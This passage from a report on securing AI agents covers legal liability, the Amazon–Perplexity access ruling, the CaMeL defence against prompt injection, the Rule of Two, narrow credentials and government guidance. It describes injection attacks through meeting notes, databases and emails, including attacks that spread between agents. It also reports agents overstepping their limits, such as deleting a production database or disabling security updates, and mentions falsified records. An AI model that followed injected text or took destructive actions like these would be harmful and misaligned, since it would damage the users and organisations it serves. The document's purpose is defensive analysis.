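A customer whose data leaked can claim compensation from the bank under Article 82 of the GDPR. The bank escapes liability only if it proves that it was in no way responsible. A processor is liable if it broke its own GDPR duties or ignored the bank's lawful instructions. If both are responsible, the customer can recover the whole amount from either, and the two then divide the cost. The bank could also be fined up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, for breaking the GDPR's core principles.

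The customer's position is less clear when the agent causes a loss without misusing personal data, for example by giving wrong advice about a fee. Ordinary contract law and consumer law then apply, and these vary between countries. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger because its website's chatbot had given the passenger wrong information about a refund. The tribunal rejected the idea that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions.

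If the agent pays refunds to a fraudster, the bank bears the loss unless its contract with the vendor provides otherwise. The EU's new product liability rules, due to apply from 9 December 2026, treat software as a product, but they would not reimburse the bank because they compensate individuals for harms such as injury and damaged property.

### Amazon v. Perplexity: whose permission counts

A bank's agent uses systems that the bank owns or has a contract to use, but an agent that works for a customer may enter a site whose owner doesn't want it there. In the United States, Amazon and the AI company Perplexity are in court over whether the customer's permission is enough to make that access legal.

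Perplexity's Comet browser includes an assistant that can shop on Amazon through the user's account. According to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), Amazon told Perplexity before Comet's release that it would not authorise this. Perplexity declined to send the label that would have let Amazon recognise and block the assistant.

Amazon (2025) complained in an October letter that Perplexity's terms let it collect passwords and payment details while disclaiming responsibility for their security. Amazon also objected that Comet gave customers a worse shopping experience, for instance by not offering to add products to an existing delivery. Amazon sued in November under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), a federal law against unauthorised access to computers, and a similar California law.

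In March 2026, a district judge ordered Perplexity to stop using Comet to access Amazon customers' accounts while the case continued. Engadget's *Amazon wins a temporary injunction against Perplexity's Comet browser* quotes her finding that Comet enters accounts "with the Amazon user's permission but without authorization by Amazon". On that view, an agent needs permission from the site's owner as well as the customer.

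On 4 August, the Ninth Circuit lifted the order. WSGR Data Advisor's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) calls it the first federal appeals court to consider how the CFAA applies to such agents. The assistant takes screenshots on the user's computer and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions for the next step. Only the user's computer communicates with Amazon. As Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) explains, the court therefore concluded that the user, not Perplexity, accessed Amazon, with the assistant as a tool, and that Perplexity had probably not broken either law.

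The court therefore decided who had accessed the site. It did not hold that a customer's permission overrides a site owner's refusal. Cooley notes that the outcome could differ for an agent with more autonomy, or one whose developer's servers contact the site directly. The decision is a weak basis for a general rule, because the same agent doing the same shopping for the same person might be lawful in a browser on the user's laptop but unlawful in one on the developer's servers.

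EFF, a digital rights group that filed a brief in the case, thinks the court got both the law and the technology right, because users operate the tool. Judge Milan Smith warned in his opinion that an injunction "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology", as quoted in MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

Amazon asked the court to reconsider, arguing that the ruling weakened site owners' ability to set terms for "potentially destructive" agents entering secure systems (MediaPost, *Amazon Presses Perplexity Shopping Agent Ban*). The Software & Information Industry Association filed a brief supporting Amazon. It argued that the judges overlooked evidence of Perplexity's control over the assistant and left "profound uncertainty" about when operators are responsible for their agents' actions (MLex, *Software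 group backs rehearing in Amazon case against Perplexity AI*, 2026).

The court found Amazon's security concerns unconvincing. In demonstrations that August, Zenity showed that one email could make a browser assistant act against its user. This suggests that site owners have some reason to worry about agents in their customers' accounts, but it does not show that Comet had harmed Amazon, which Amazon needed to prove to get an injunction.

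On 10 September, the Ninth Circuit left its August ruling in place. Everything-PR describes this as a refusal to rehear the case before a larger panel. The case continues, because the ruling concerned only a temporary order.

Eleven days later, Amazon filed an amended complaint that relies on contract law and accuses Perplexity of misleading the appeals court. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports Amazon's claim that Perplexity's own servers contradicted what it told the judges. Amazon had also just begun blocking Muse, Meta's personal agent, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from it. The notice to Muse users says that their agent's access violates conditions that Amazon's customers have accepted. A contract normally binds only those who agreed to it, so this approach may be easier to use against customers than against the companies that make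 their agents.

The August ruling also matters to businesses that deploy agents. If the user is the one who enters a site, a company that sends an agent to a supplier's website may count as the user and may be responsible for what the agent does there.

EU payment law has already settled a version of this dispute for banks. If a customer agrees, a licensed company may read the customer's payment account or start a payment from it, even if the bank objects or has no contract with the company. The company must identify itself to the bank each time. This seems a better compromise than a rule based on whose computer sent the request, because one of Amazon's complaints about both Comet and Muse is that the agents do not identify themselves.

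### Whether agents need new rules

The ICO expects organisations to apply existing law to their use of agents. It accepts that agents make transparency and other duties harder to meet, but says a controller's obligations stay the same. It also says that the choice of an agent's tools and data strongly affects how the law applies, and it considers it poor implementation to connect an agent to databases it does not need. Older laws can also apply to new conduct. For example, California sued OpenAI over the July break-in under the state's general unfair competition law.

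Chu thinks there is a "regulatory vacuum" and lists four missing rules. The bank's example shows that each gap is smaller than that phrase suggests, at least in European finance.

| Rule that Chu finds missing | What applies to the bank | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Detailed logs of agents' actions | GDPR accountability, DORA incident records, AI Act logs for high-risk systems | Which details of each tool call to keep |
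| Human approval of serious, irreversible actions | GDPR review of significant decisions, AI Act oversight of high-risk systems | Actions that are not decisions about a person, such as deleting a database |
| Liability when several agents cause harm together | GDPR liability for personal data | Other kinds of loss |
| Security certification for tools | DORA checks on suppliers | Tools that firms outside finance use |

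From December 2027, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act will also set security requirements for much commercial software, probably including some MCP servers.

Both sides agree that the organisation using the agent is responsible for it. They disagree about whether the law should specify in advance what that organisation must do. The GDPR requires "appropriate" security and leaves the organisation to decide what that means. The standard can therefore rise as attacks and defences change, but an organisation may learn only after a breach that its precautions were inadequate. Chu argues for specific rules on the grounds that organisations pay for precautions while customers and other outsiders suffer much of the harm, so too few organisations will take precautions voluntarily.

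General duties are probably enough for the bank, because its regulators can ask to see its contracts and logs. The case for new rules is stronger for a business like PocketOS. DORA does not apply to software for car-rental firms, and the GDPR protects the people whose data is in a database, not the businesses that depend on it. A rule requiring a delay before irreversible deletions would have helped PocketOS's customers more than any of the duties in the table.

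A general rule requiring human approval is harder to justify, because a company could collect approvals from people who click without checking and then claim it had done enough.

The case for extending incident reporting is stronger. DORA already requires banks to report major failures, whether or not an attacker caused them. Most other businesses have to report an agent's mistake only if it involves personal data. Wider reporting would help show what goes wrong with agents, but only if businesses stated in their reports whether an agent was involved. Even then, no one could calculate a failure rate from the reports, because DORA doesn't require banks to report how many tasks succeeded.

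## CaMeL: a design that limits what a deceived agent can do

The GDPR requires "appropriate" security but doesn't specify how a bank should build an agent. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), by Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind and elsewhere, proposes a design called CaMeL, short for "capabilities for machine learning". The design assumes that attackers will sometimes deceive the model, and uses the surrounding software to limit what the deception can achieve.

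CaMeL builds on a two-model design that Willison published in 2023. One model plans the work and never reads untrusted text. The other reads untrusted text and has no tools.

### Planning before reading

Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, describes an example from the paper in which a user asks an assistant to send Bob the document he requested at the last meeting. The user says that Bob's email address and the document's name are in the meeting notes.

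An ordinary agent would read the notes and then decide what to do, so anyone who could edit the notes could influence that decision. In CaMeL, the planning model sees only the user's request and the descriptions of the tools. It writes a complete program before anything opens the notes. Simplified, the program might look like this:

```
notes   = find_notes("last meeting")
title   = reader("Which document did Bob want?", notes)
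address = reader("What is Bob's email address?", notes)
file    = fetch_file(title)
send_email(to=address, attachment=file)
```

The second model, the "reader", receives the notes and a question and can only return an answer in the format the program specifies, such as an email address. An interpreter, which is conventional software, runs the program line by line and makes the tool calls.

The interpreter also tags every value with where it came from and who may read it. The address came from the notes, so it carries the notes' tag. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, a short function written in advance. As Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026) explain in *CaMeLoT*, the policy examines the call, its inputs and their tags, then allows or refuses the call. A policy for sending email might accept any address in the company's directory and ask the user about the rest.

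CaMeL thus gives an agent the fixed purposes that Hardy's solution relied on, since the program exists before an outsider's text can affect it.

### Which manipulations survive

Suppose an attacker adds a line to the notes telling the assistant to send the salary spreadsheet to an outside address. The attack fails however persuasive the line is, because the planning model never receives it, the model that reads the notes cannot send anything, and the program contains no step that sends the spreadsheet.

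A cleverer attacker replaces Bob's address in the notes with their own. The program stays the same, but it sends the document to the attacker. Separating the two models doesn't prevent this. Debenedetti and colleagues identified this flaw in Willison's original design and added the tags and policies to address it. A policy that accepts only known addresses will block the email or require the user's approval. But the email will still go out if the attacker has an account at the company and the policy allows every address in the directory.

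The attacker could instead leave the address unchanged and write that Bob had asked for the salary spreadsheet. A policy that checks whether Bob may read that file would stop this, but one that checks only the address would not. If Bob is the attacker, this would be enough for him to get the file.

Some manipulations don't involve a forbidden tool call. If the user asks only for a summary of the notes, a false statement in them can make the summary false. A program may also check the notes and send the contract if Bob has confirmed, or a reminder if he hasn't. An attacker who can alter the notes can then choose which branch runs, but can't add a new one. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) calls this "branch steering".

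### What the guarantee covers

CaMeL aims to guarantee control-flow integrity, which *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) defines as confining the agent to a plan that depends only on the user's instruction and other trusted information. Policies also guarantee that every tool call obeys the rules someone has written. Neither guarantee weakens with repetition, so an attacker gains nothing by sending the same injection 200 times.

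However, the "other trusted information" includes the tool descriptions. If a company connects a stranger's MCP server, a poisoned description goes straight to the planning model, and CaMeL offers no protection against it.

A user can also give an attacker control by accident. In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) reran CaMeL without policies on a task that told the agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. The planning model wrote a loop that could run whichever tool the file named, so whoever wrote the file controlled the agent. In one of the two attacks that succeeded in CaMeL's original evaluation, a document similarly told the agent whom to pay. In the other, the agent only quoted a hotel review containing the attacker's words, but the benchmark counted the quotation as a successful attack.

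The guarantee also depends on the interpreter tracking every value correctly, and Garby and colleagues found gaps. For example, a program might change a variable only when a customer's balance is low. CaMeL tags the variable as secret if the change happens, but not if it doesn't, so an unchanged variable can reveal a high balance without carrying a tag. An outsider can't write the program, so this gap is hard to exploit. A more practical worry is that CaMeL could treat an untrusted value as trusted once it is inserted into longer text.

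### The cost in completed tasks

In their own tests, Debenedetti and colleagues reported that CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo's ordinary tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. Later tests by other researchers suggest that the size of this gap depends heavily on the policies. Garby and colleagues ran CaMeL on AgentDojo's banking tasks with two newer models, with and without policies.

| Model | Policies | Tasks completed when nobody attacked | Successful attacks in completed runs |
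|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Off | 32 of 48 (67%) | 1 of 240 |
| GPT-5.2 | On | 18 of 48 (38%) | 0 of 231 |
| MiMo-v2.5 | Off | 34 of 48 (71%) | 4 of 382 |
| MiMo-v2.5 | On | 18 of 48 (38%) | 0 of 357 |

Separating the two models stopped almost every attack. Adding the policies stopped the rest but roughly halved the number of completed tasks. Garby and colleagues also cite a test on AgentDojo's Slack tasks in which CaMeL with policies completed only 7 of 21.

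These figures probably understate the value of policies. AgentDojo's attacks are fixed, but an attacker who knew that the target used CaMeL would switch from planting instructions to planting false values, which policies are designed to catch.

Peters-Gill and colleagues tested CaMeL without policies in a version of AgentDojo that splits each job among several agents. The average attack success rate across five models fell from 12.9% without CaMeL to 0.2% with it. Most of that improvement came from two older models, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. GPT-5.5 resisted all 949 attacks without CaMeL, so adding CaMeL gave it no extra protection on this test. Peters-Gill and colleagues caution that stronger, adaptive attacks might still succeed against GPT-5.5.

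Most of the lost tasks failed because the planning model had to commit to a program before seeing any data. If the meeting notes said that Bob's address was in an attachment, an ordinary agent could open the attachment, but CaMeL could do so only if the program had allowed for it. Better models anticipate more of these complications. On AssetOpsBench, a set of industrial maintenance tasks, CaMeL reduced the completion rate by 21.6 percentage points on average, but by only 13.4 points for the two strongest models.

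Garby and colleagues' own agent, Randori, shows that strict tracking need not reduce an agent's usefulness so much. With its checks always on, Randori completed 36 of the 48 banking tasks on GPT-5.2, partly because it lets the planning model approve certain uses of untrusted data in advance. The researchers also have a machine-checked proof that its tracking is sound. Across three models, attacks succeeded in two of 1,296 attacked runs, both times because the user had told the agent to make whatever payment a file specified.

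CaMeL also adds calls to a second model, the reader, which take time and money. The reader can be smaller and cheaper than the planner because its task is easier. Willison points out that it might run on the user's own machine, which would keep the meeting notes away from the planning model's provider.

### Several agents, and agents that use a screen

Giving every agent its own copy of CaMeL doesn't make the group secure. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system in which a coordinating agent could call a database agent and a notification agent. They hid an instruction in the database to email the data to an outside address, then asked the system to send a summary of job applicants to Julie on Slack.

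The coordinator's planning model never read the database, but its program put the summary into a message to the notification agent. That agent treated the message as a request from its user, so its planning model read the hidden instruction and wrote a program that also sent the email. Splitting messages between agents into two parts, one for trusted instructions and one for values that the receiving planner can't see, eliminated the remaining 0.2% of successful attacks in the tests.

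Planning ahead is harder for an agent that clicks around a screen, because the planner can't know what will appear. Foerster and colleagues had the planner write branches in advance for many possibilities. Their programs averaged 213 lines, compared with 52 for AgentDojo tasks, and the agent kept at most 57% of the performance of leading models. An advertisement disguised as a cookie notice could still lead it to a malicious site. Policies help little here, because the effect of a click at a given position depends on what is on the screen.

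Nikolaou and colleagues address another weakness of CaMeL, which checks each call only when the program reaches it. If a security team requires approval before an agent disconnects a computer from the network, CaMeL could do an hour of analysis before detecting that its program had skipped the approval. Their system, CaMeLoT, checks the whole program before it starts and sends any violation back to the planner for repair, though it may reject some safe programs.

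### What has reached products

The security vendor Sophos says that no production-grade implementation of CaMeL exists. But in May 2026, Microsoft added a related label-tracking system called FIDES to its software for building agents, as an experimental feature (*Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent*, 2026).

In Microsoft's example, an agent handles bug reports on a public website, and one report tells it to post the contents of a secret file as a comment. FIDES labels the file private and lets the comment tool accept only public material, so it blocks the comment even if the report fools the model. The weak point is that FIDES treats output from unlabelled tools as trusted and public, so a developer who forgets one label may leave a security hole without noticing.

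Google's Chrome browser uses a looser version of the idea. Parker (2025), in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, describes a separate model that checks whether each proposed action serves the user's goal. The checker receives a description of the action but none of the web page, so instructions on the page can't reach it directly. Google Cloud says this checker is part of Chrome's auto browse feature. The checker still relies on a model's judgement, so it can't offer CaMeL's guarantee. Chrome also limits which sites the agent can use for a task.

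Anthropic relies on containment, according to ZenML's *Containment Architectures for AI Agents Across Product Lines*, which summarises the company's May 2026 account. Anthropic runs agents in sandboxes and restricts their outgoing traffic, but data has still left through approved domains. EchoLeak exploited the same weakness.

### The Rule of Two

A company can apply a simpler rule without a new interpreter. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) bars an agent from processing untrusted input, having sensitive access and causing outside effects all in one session. According to Blockchain.News' *Meta Introduces Agents Rule of Two for Enhanced AI Security*, a person should supervise any task that needs all three, for example by approving the agent's actions.

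Sending Bob his document needs all three, because outsiders may have edited the notes, the document is private and the email leaves the system. The Rule of Two would require a person to be involved every time, whereas CaMeL could send the document without one if Bob's address were in the directory. But somebody has to write and maintain CaMeL's policies, while a manager can apply the Rule of Two with a list of the agent's tools.

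The rule works only to the extent that sessions are kept separate. OpenClaw stored text from web pages in its long-term memory, so an injection could return in a later session that seemed to involve no untrusted input.

A diagram in Conffab's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) labels every combination of two properties "Safe", but that label is accurate at most for prompt injection. The PocketOS agent had access to a sensitive system and could change it, but Crane's account mentions no untrusted input. The agent would therefore have passed the test, even though it deleted the database.

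### Credentials that last for one task

OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) points out that a valid credential may let an agent into a system without settling which actions it is authorised to take. One response is to issue a new credential for each task. For Bob's document, the assistant could receive a token that lets it read the meeting notes and one project folder, send a single email, and do nothing more after ten minutes. A hijacked assistant could then misdirect one email with files from one folder, which is much less harmful than exposing the whole mailbox.

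Giving tokens a short life helps protect those that people leave lying around, like the one the PocketOS agent found. It does little against an agent that misuses a token during a task, since the PocketOS deletion took nine seconds. A narrow scope still limits what the agent can do in that time. Dehghantanha also lists over-broad tokens as a typical precondition for attackers moving from one cloud service into others.

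Deciding what access a task needs is difficult. If the assistant can request more access after reading the notes, an attacker may have prompted the request. It would be better to issue the token based on CaMeL's program, because the program lists the necessary tools before an outsider's text can influence the choice.

### Asking a person

All of these measures fall back on human approval when a rule can't settle the matter, but many applications don't offer it. Majeed, Mahmoud and Nadi (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications*, examined the code of 1,723 applications that connect models to MCP servers. Of these, 77.2% let the user choose in advance which servers or tools are active, but only 37.2% ask for approval before a tool runs. 20.0% do neither, so nothing in the application prevents the model from running any connected tool.

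The study, published in July, used a language model to classify the code. When the researchers checked 30 applications by hand, 96.5% of the model's answers were right. They counted GitHub projects with at least ten stars, not users, so the results don't show how many people see approval requests. Not every missing request is a fault, since some actions, such as searching for train times, don't need approval. An application that does ask may get only one real decision from the user, as with one in the study that lets the user choose to allow a tool "always".

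Asking people also achieves little if they don't read the request, and fewer than half of the practitioners in Salerno and colleagues' survey said they read requests carefully. The answers are self-reported, so the true share may be lower. Records of how long each request stayed on screen would be better evidence.

Users predictably become careless about approving requests. If an employee saw 100 requests a day and one malicious request a month, approving everything would be the right decision 1,999 times out of 2,000 over 20 working days. Debenedetti and colleagues acknowledge this "user fatigue" as a limit of CaMeL. Strict tracking can make it worse by generating more requests. In FIDES, once the agent has read one untrusted bug report, everything it does afterwards counts as untrusted unless the developer removes the report. Expertise is not a reliable defence either. Willison mentions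 that Troy Hunt, a security researcher, fell for a phishing attack when he was jet-lagged.

Fewer and more informative approval requests should work better. Chrome's agent is designed to pause before payments, messages and other consequential steps, and sometimes asks the user to complete the step. Software that tracks where values came from could also make its requests more useful. Instead of "Send email?", it could show "This address comes from the meeting notes and is not in your contacts", which gives Bob's colleague a reason to check the address.

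The approval should also cover only what the person saw. *SecureClaw* (Ma and Schmid, 2026) proposes tying each approval to one exact request, including the recipient and the file version. The approval expires and works only once. If a hijacked agent changes the recipient afterwards, the software refuses to send. In tests with GPT-4o mini, an older model, SecureClaw as a whole reduced successful AgentDojo attacks from 31.5% to 0.6%, while completed tasks fell from 70% to 61%. SecureClaw can't help if the person approves a false address.

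### Which harm each measure addresses

| Measure | Exposed data | Abused permissions | Damage without an attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL | Blocks forbidden recipients if the tags and policies are right | Stops outsiders' text from adding tool calls | Helps only if a policy forbids the action |
| Rule of Two | Keeps injected text away from secrets or from a way out | Keeps injected text away from sensitive systems or from actions | Little effect |
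| Task-limited credentials | Limit what the agent can read | Limit what a hijacked agent can do | Limit the size of a mistake |
| Human approval | Can catch a wrong recipient | Can catch an unexpected action | Can catch a mistake that the person recognises |

Narrow credentials are the only measure in the table that reduces all three harms without relying on someone to notice a problem or write a rule against it in advance. An organisation can start using them with the agents it already has.

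None of these measures stops the agent from making its own mistakes. CaMeL protects the planning model from outsiders but treats the program that model writes as trusted. If a user asked it to delete old test data and it mistook the production database for a test copy, every value in the program could be trustworthy, and the deletion would go ahead unless a policy forbade it. Peters-Gill and colleagues saw a milder version of this in their tests. When an agent couldn't find data for the machine or dates the user had specified, it sometimes returned data for similar ones, and the program that had requested the data continued as normal.

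## Careful adoption: the guidance of six cyber agencies

An organisation can issue agents narrow credentials today, but it must also decide which jobs to give them, who answers for the results, and when to allow more access. On 1 May 2026, six government cyber agencies published joint advice on these decisions. CISA (2026) announced it with the US National Security Agency and the national cyber security centres of Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. *Multi Agency Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Systems* (2026), a summary by the law firm Mayer Brown, counts more than 100 recommendations. None is legally binding, though the firm thinks they may influence what regulators expect.

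### Five classes of risk

The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, which all six agencies wrote, sorts the risks into five classes.

Privilege risks come from giving an agent more access than its task needs. Design and configuration risks come from how people set up the system, for example if they have it check permissions only at startup. Behaviour risks arise when an agent pursues a goal in a way nobody intended. For example, an agent told to maximise a server's uptime might turn off security updates because they require restarts.

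Structural risks come from the connections between agents, tools and data, through which one agent's invented answer can become another agent's input. Accountability risks arise when nobody can establish what caused an action. If several agents contribute to a wrong payment, investigators may not be able to tell which agent or design choice was at fault.

The classes overlap. The PocketOS incident fits at least three of them, since the token was too powerful, the backups were on the same volume as the data, and the agent chose to delete that volume. The list is therefore more useful for finding risks than for classifying them.

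### The procurement agent

The agencies illustrate privilege risks with the example of a company that lets an agent approve purchases and correspond with suppliers. To avoid friction, the company gives the agent broad access to its finance systems, email and contracts, and reviews the permissions only once, at deployment. Other agents come to rely on the first agent's output. An attacker then takes over a minor tool that the agent uses, and uses it to change contracts and approve payments. The logs show permitted actions by a trusted agent, which delays detection.

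This agent is another confused deputy. The company also should not have deployed it in this form, because the agencies say that organisations "should only use agentic AI for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks". They also suggest considering whether a repetitive process needs an agent, since simplifying or dropping the process may be safer.

A company that followed this advice could still have an agent compare published prices or draft routine questions to suppliers. It is less clear whether the advice allows an agent to check invoices against purchase orders. The agent would have no power to pay anyone, but the invoices might be confidential, and the guidance doesn't define "low-risk" or "non-sensitive".

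### Eight decisions

The guidance covers designing, developing, deploying and operating an agent in turn, so its advice on a topic such as identity appears in several places. A company buying an agent may find a series of decisions easier to work through.

The agencies tell organisations to define who owns each risk, but do not say which job that person should hold. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), published by Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, is more specific. It suggests that senior leaders set the permitted uses and the limits on data, product teams build and test the agent, and cybersecurity teams set the basic protections. Neither document says what results would justify wider access. For the procurement agent, a company might use tests like these:

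| Subject | Decision | Who makes it | What would justify wider access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inventory and identity | Whether the agent may operate, and who owns it | Head of procurement, with IT keeping the register | Every logged action traces to a registered agent and a named owner |
| Permissions | What the agent can read and change | Owners of the finance, email and contract systems | Genuine tasks fail without the access, and the current credentials open nothing unexpected |
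| Data | Which contracts and messages the agent can read | Senior managers, with privacy staff | Testers using restricted accounts cannot extract other departments' data |
| Third-party tools | Which tools and versions may connect | Security team | The exact version passes a code review and a sandbox test |
| Irreversible acts | Which acts need approval, and from whom | Finance director | Approvers catch false requests that testers have planted |
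| Logging | What to record, and who can delete it | Security and audit teams | An auditor can explain a sample of payments from the logs |
| Staged rollout | When to widen or withdraw access | Head of procurement, with a veto for the security team | Errors stay below a limit that the company chose beforehand |
| Recovery | How to stop the agent and reverse its actions | IT and finance teams | Staff complete a timed drill |

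### Identity, permissions and data

The agencies want each agent to have its own cryptographic identity and an entry in a register. Staff should regularly compare the register with the agents that are running, and the company's systems should refuse any agent or key that is missing from it. A separate identity would have let IT cut off the procurement agent alone, but it would not have stopped the attack, because the attacker acted through the agent itself.

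IMDA adds that an employee should not be able to give an agent more authority than the employee has. The guidance illustrates the risk with a malicious insider outside the IT department who asks an update agent to install a security patch and "clean up the firewall logs". The agent deletes the logs because its own permissions allow it, regardless of who asks. IMDA concedes that current identity systems do not work well when one agent works for several people with different permissions, as an agent serving a whole procurement department does.

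The agencies recommend checking permissions on every request instead of relying on a decision made at start-up, and issuing short-lived credentials for privileged actions. The procurement agent might need to read purchase orders and propose payments, but it has no obvious need to change a supplier's bank details. Operators can use the log of refused requests to find permissions the agent needs but lacks. They have to read it critically, because injected instructions can also cause refusals.

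In one of IMDA's case studies on data access, the consultancy Knovel Engineering tested an internal agent at the property company City Developments Limited, using seven user accounts and four areas of data. Testers signed in with restricted accounts and gradually moved their questions towards data those accounts weren't allowed to see. For example, they asked about a hotel's revenue from an account limited to property data. They then compared the answers with those that authorised accounts received. A company could test its procurement agent in the same way, by signing in as the person who buys stationery and asking about a confidential contract.

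In another case study, Terminal 3, a data-privacy company, runs a payroll agent that receives reference numbers in place of salaries and bank details, so it can't leak the real figures. Separate protected hardware holds those figures, does the calculations, and blocks any action beyond the limits the human resources director has set for that month. Terminal 3 sells this kind of technology. The method suits arithmetic better than comparing contracts, because an agent has to read contracts to compare them.

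### Tools and payments

The agencies advise limiting agents to an approved list of tools and versions, and checking regularly that these are still secure. They also want tool descriptions in a standard format without persuasive language, because agents more often choose tools with persuasive descriptions. As with MCP servers, a list of versions is less reliable for remote tools than for software on the company's own machines.

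The attacker in the procurement example got in through what the agencies call a "low-risk tool". The tool may have been harmless alone, but it was connected to an agent that could approve payments. The security team should therefore rate a tool by what an attacker who took it over could reach through the agent.

The agencies say that the system's designers or operators, not the agent, must decide when irreversible actions need approval. Their examples of such actions include deleting critical records and sending data out of the network. For payments, Khoo, Foo and Lee (2025), in *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities*, suggest that the agent should only be able to propose a transaction, which a separate program carries out. That program could refuse any payment that goes to an unfamiliar bank account or exceeds the purchase order, whatever led the agent to propose it. People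 would then need to examine only the exceptions.

IMDA recommends auditing human approval by measuring how often people reject or change the agent's actions and how long they take to respond. A low rejection rate is ambiguous because it can result from either a good agent or a careless reviewer. Suppose staff receive 500 payment requests a month and reject two. Testers could add 20 false requests, with the payment system set to block them, and count how many the staff catch. Catching 19 would make the low rejection rate reassuring, while catching only four would mean that human approval isn't an effective check.

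Approvals that last too long are another weakness. Tencent's coding assistant, CodeBuddy, needs new approval in each session before it edits files, but a user's approval of a system command can be permanent for that project or command. System commands seem to need the stricter rule more than file edits do, since the PocketOS agent deleted the database with a single command. Tencent says CodeBuddy also checks for suspicious commands and can request approval again.

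### Logs and accountability

The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners recommend recording prompts, tool calls, permission changes, and the agent's reasoning. Agents should have no write access to the logs, and a person should review any request to delete them. The company should also use independent monitoring systems to compare what the agent reports with what other systems recorded. The falsified records at OpenAI show why this is good advice.

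To detect the fraud in the procurement example, an auditor needs to know what led to each action, which even a complete list of actions would not show. If the log records the information the agent retrieved before each payment, the auditor can look for payments that began with a tool's response and have no matching purchase order.

The agent's recorded reasoning deserves less trust than its tool calls, since IMDA warns that it may not faithfully explain what the agent did.

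The agencies acknowledge that such logs are long, repetitive and hard to search. They recommend storage-efficient methods but don't say which entries to drop. For the procurement agent, payments and contract changes warrant full records, while a summary may be enough for price searches. A regulated firm must also meet the legal duties described earlier.

A log can show what happened, but the company still needs to name the person responsible. PwC Singapore makes one person, the "use case owner", accountable for the responsible use of a report-writing agent. Other teams assess the agent's risks and maintain it, and employees must check a draft before using it. A procurement department could easily copy this arrangement, provided the owner has the power to switch the agent off.

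### Widening access and recovering from mistakes

The agencies recommend increasing an agent's access and independence in phases, and reducing them after failures. Singapore's government technology agency, GovTech, began phasing in coding assistants in October 2025. At first, only its own employees could use them, on less critical systems and without MCP servers. GovTech used this period to build central logging and a way to connect to approved servers. It is now extending the assistants to other government agencies, with contractors to follow.

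A good record in the first phase is only limited evidence that the agent is reliable. If the procurement agent handles 300 invoices without a serious error, its true error rate could still be as high as about 1%, at the usual 95% confidence level. A company that pays 1,000 invoices a month could then expect up to ten serious errors a month. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 invoices without a serious error. These calculations assume that later invoices resemble the earlier ones, but an attacker would deliberately submit invoices that differ from them.

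For recovery, the agencies recommend a tested incident plan, a way to return to an earlier version of the agent, and defaults that make it stop and ask for help when it is uncertain. In the procurement example, staff would have to revoke the agent's credentials, ask the bank to recall payments, restore the contracts and warn suppliers. They would also have to check the other agents that had relied on this one's output.

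Meanwhile, the company would still need to buy things. IMDA warns that employees may forget how to do a job after an agent takes it over, so a drill should include a day of purchasing without the agent.

### Singapore's two frameworks

Computer Weekly reported that Josephine Teo, Singapore's minister for digital development and information, announced the first version of IMDA's framework at Davos on 22 January 2026. Version 1.5 followed in May, incorporating feedback from more than 60 companies. Under it, organisations should weigh an agent's risks against its benefits, limit the risks, and decide whether they can accept what remains. In The Star's *Singapore launches framework to safeguard against rogue AI agents* (2026), Teo advises starting with uses "that are not very high risk", but the framework sets no general limit on the level of risk.

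Khoo and colleagues describe a third approach, the Agentic Risk and Capability (ARC) Framework. A team using it looks for risks in an agent's components (such as its model and tools), in the design of the system, and in the agent's capabilities, which are the actions it can take on its own. The procurement agent's capabilities would include making business transactions, sending official communications and managing files. The team looks up the risks for each, scores their impact and likelihood from 1 to 5, and applies controls to those that reach the company's threshold on both scales.

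One of Khoo and colleagues' worked examples, a research assistant that searches the web, starts with 38 possible risks. Ten of these reach the threshold and lead to 17 controls, which is much more manageable than 100 recommendations. A second example, a tool that writes and deploys web applications, has 25 relevant risks, partly because it can do more and partly because its company sets a lower threshold. Khoo and colleagues count 48 possible risks for this tool, but their published register contains only 46, so the two figures apparently come from different versions.

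A weakness of the thresholds is that they can exempt severe risks from specific controls. Under the research assistant's thresholds of 3 for impact and 4 for likelihood, a fraudulent payment that scored 5 for impact but 2 for likelihood would need none, even if it could bankrupt the company. The scores are also guesses. In the second example, Khoo and colleagues cite Replit and give database deletion 4 out of 5 for likelihood, yet they describe such failures as relatively rare, and Cyera's collection showed that nobody knows how rare they are.

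All three documents recommend least privilege, a separate identity for each agent, logs, testing, and human approval of high-impact actions. They are not fully independent. GovTech Singapore's *Agentic Risk & Capability Framework* says its team worked with Singapore's digital ministry and cyber agency, and IMDA refers readers to that framework for a fuller list of controls. Still, the six agencies reached much the same list from a security background.

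The documents differ most on which agents to allow. The six agencies rule out sensitive work, IMDA lets each organisation judge what risk is tolerable, and the ARC Framework adds controls as an agent gains capabilities. IMDA includes a case study that conflicts with its own advice on least privilege. Stability Solutions, a blockchain company, has 26 internal agents in a system designed to have access to as much company information as possible. The six agencies say never to grant an agent broad access, especially to sensitive data.

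### Little ranking and no measured effects

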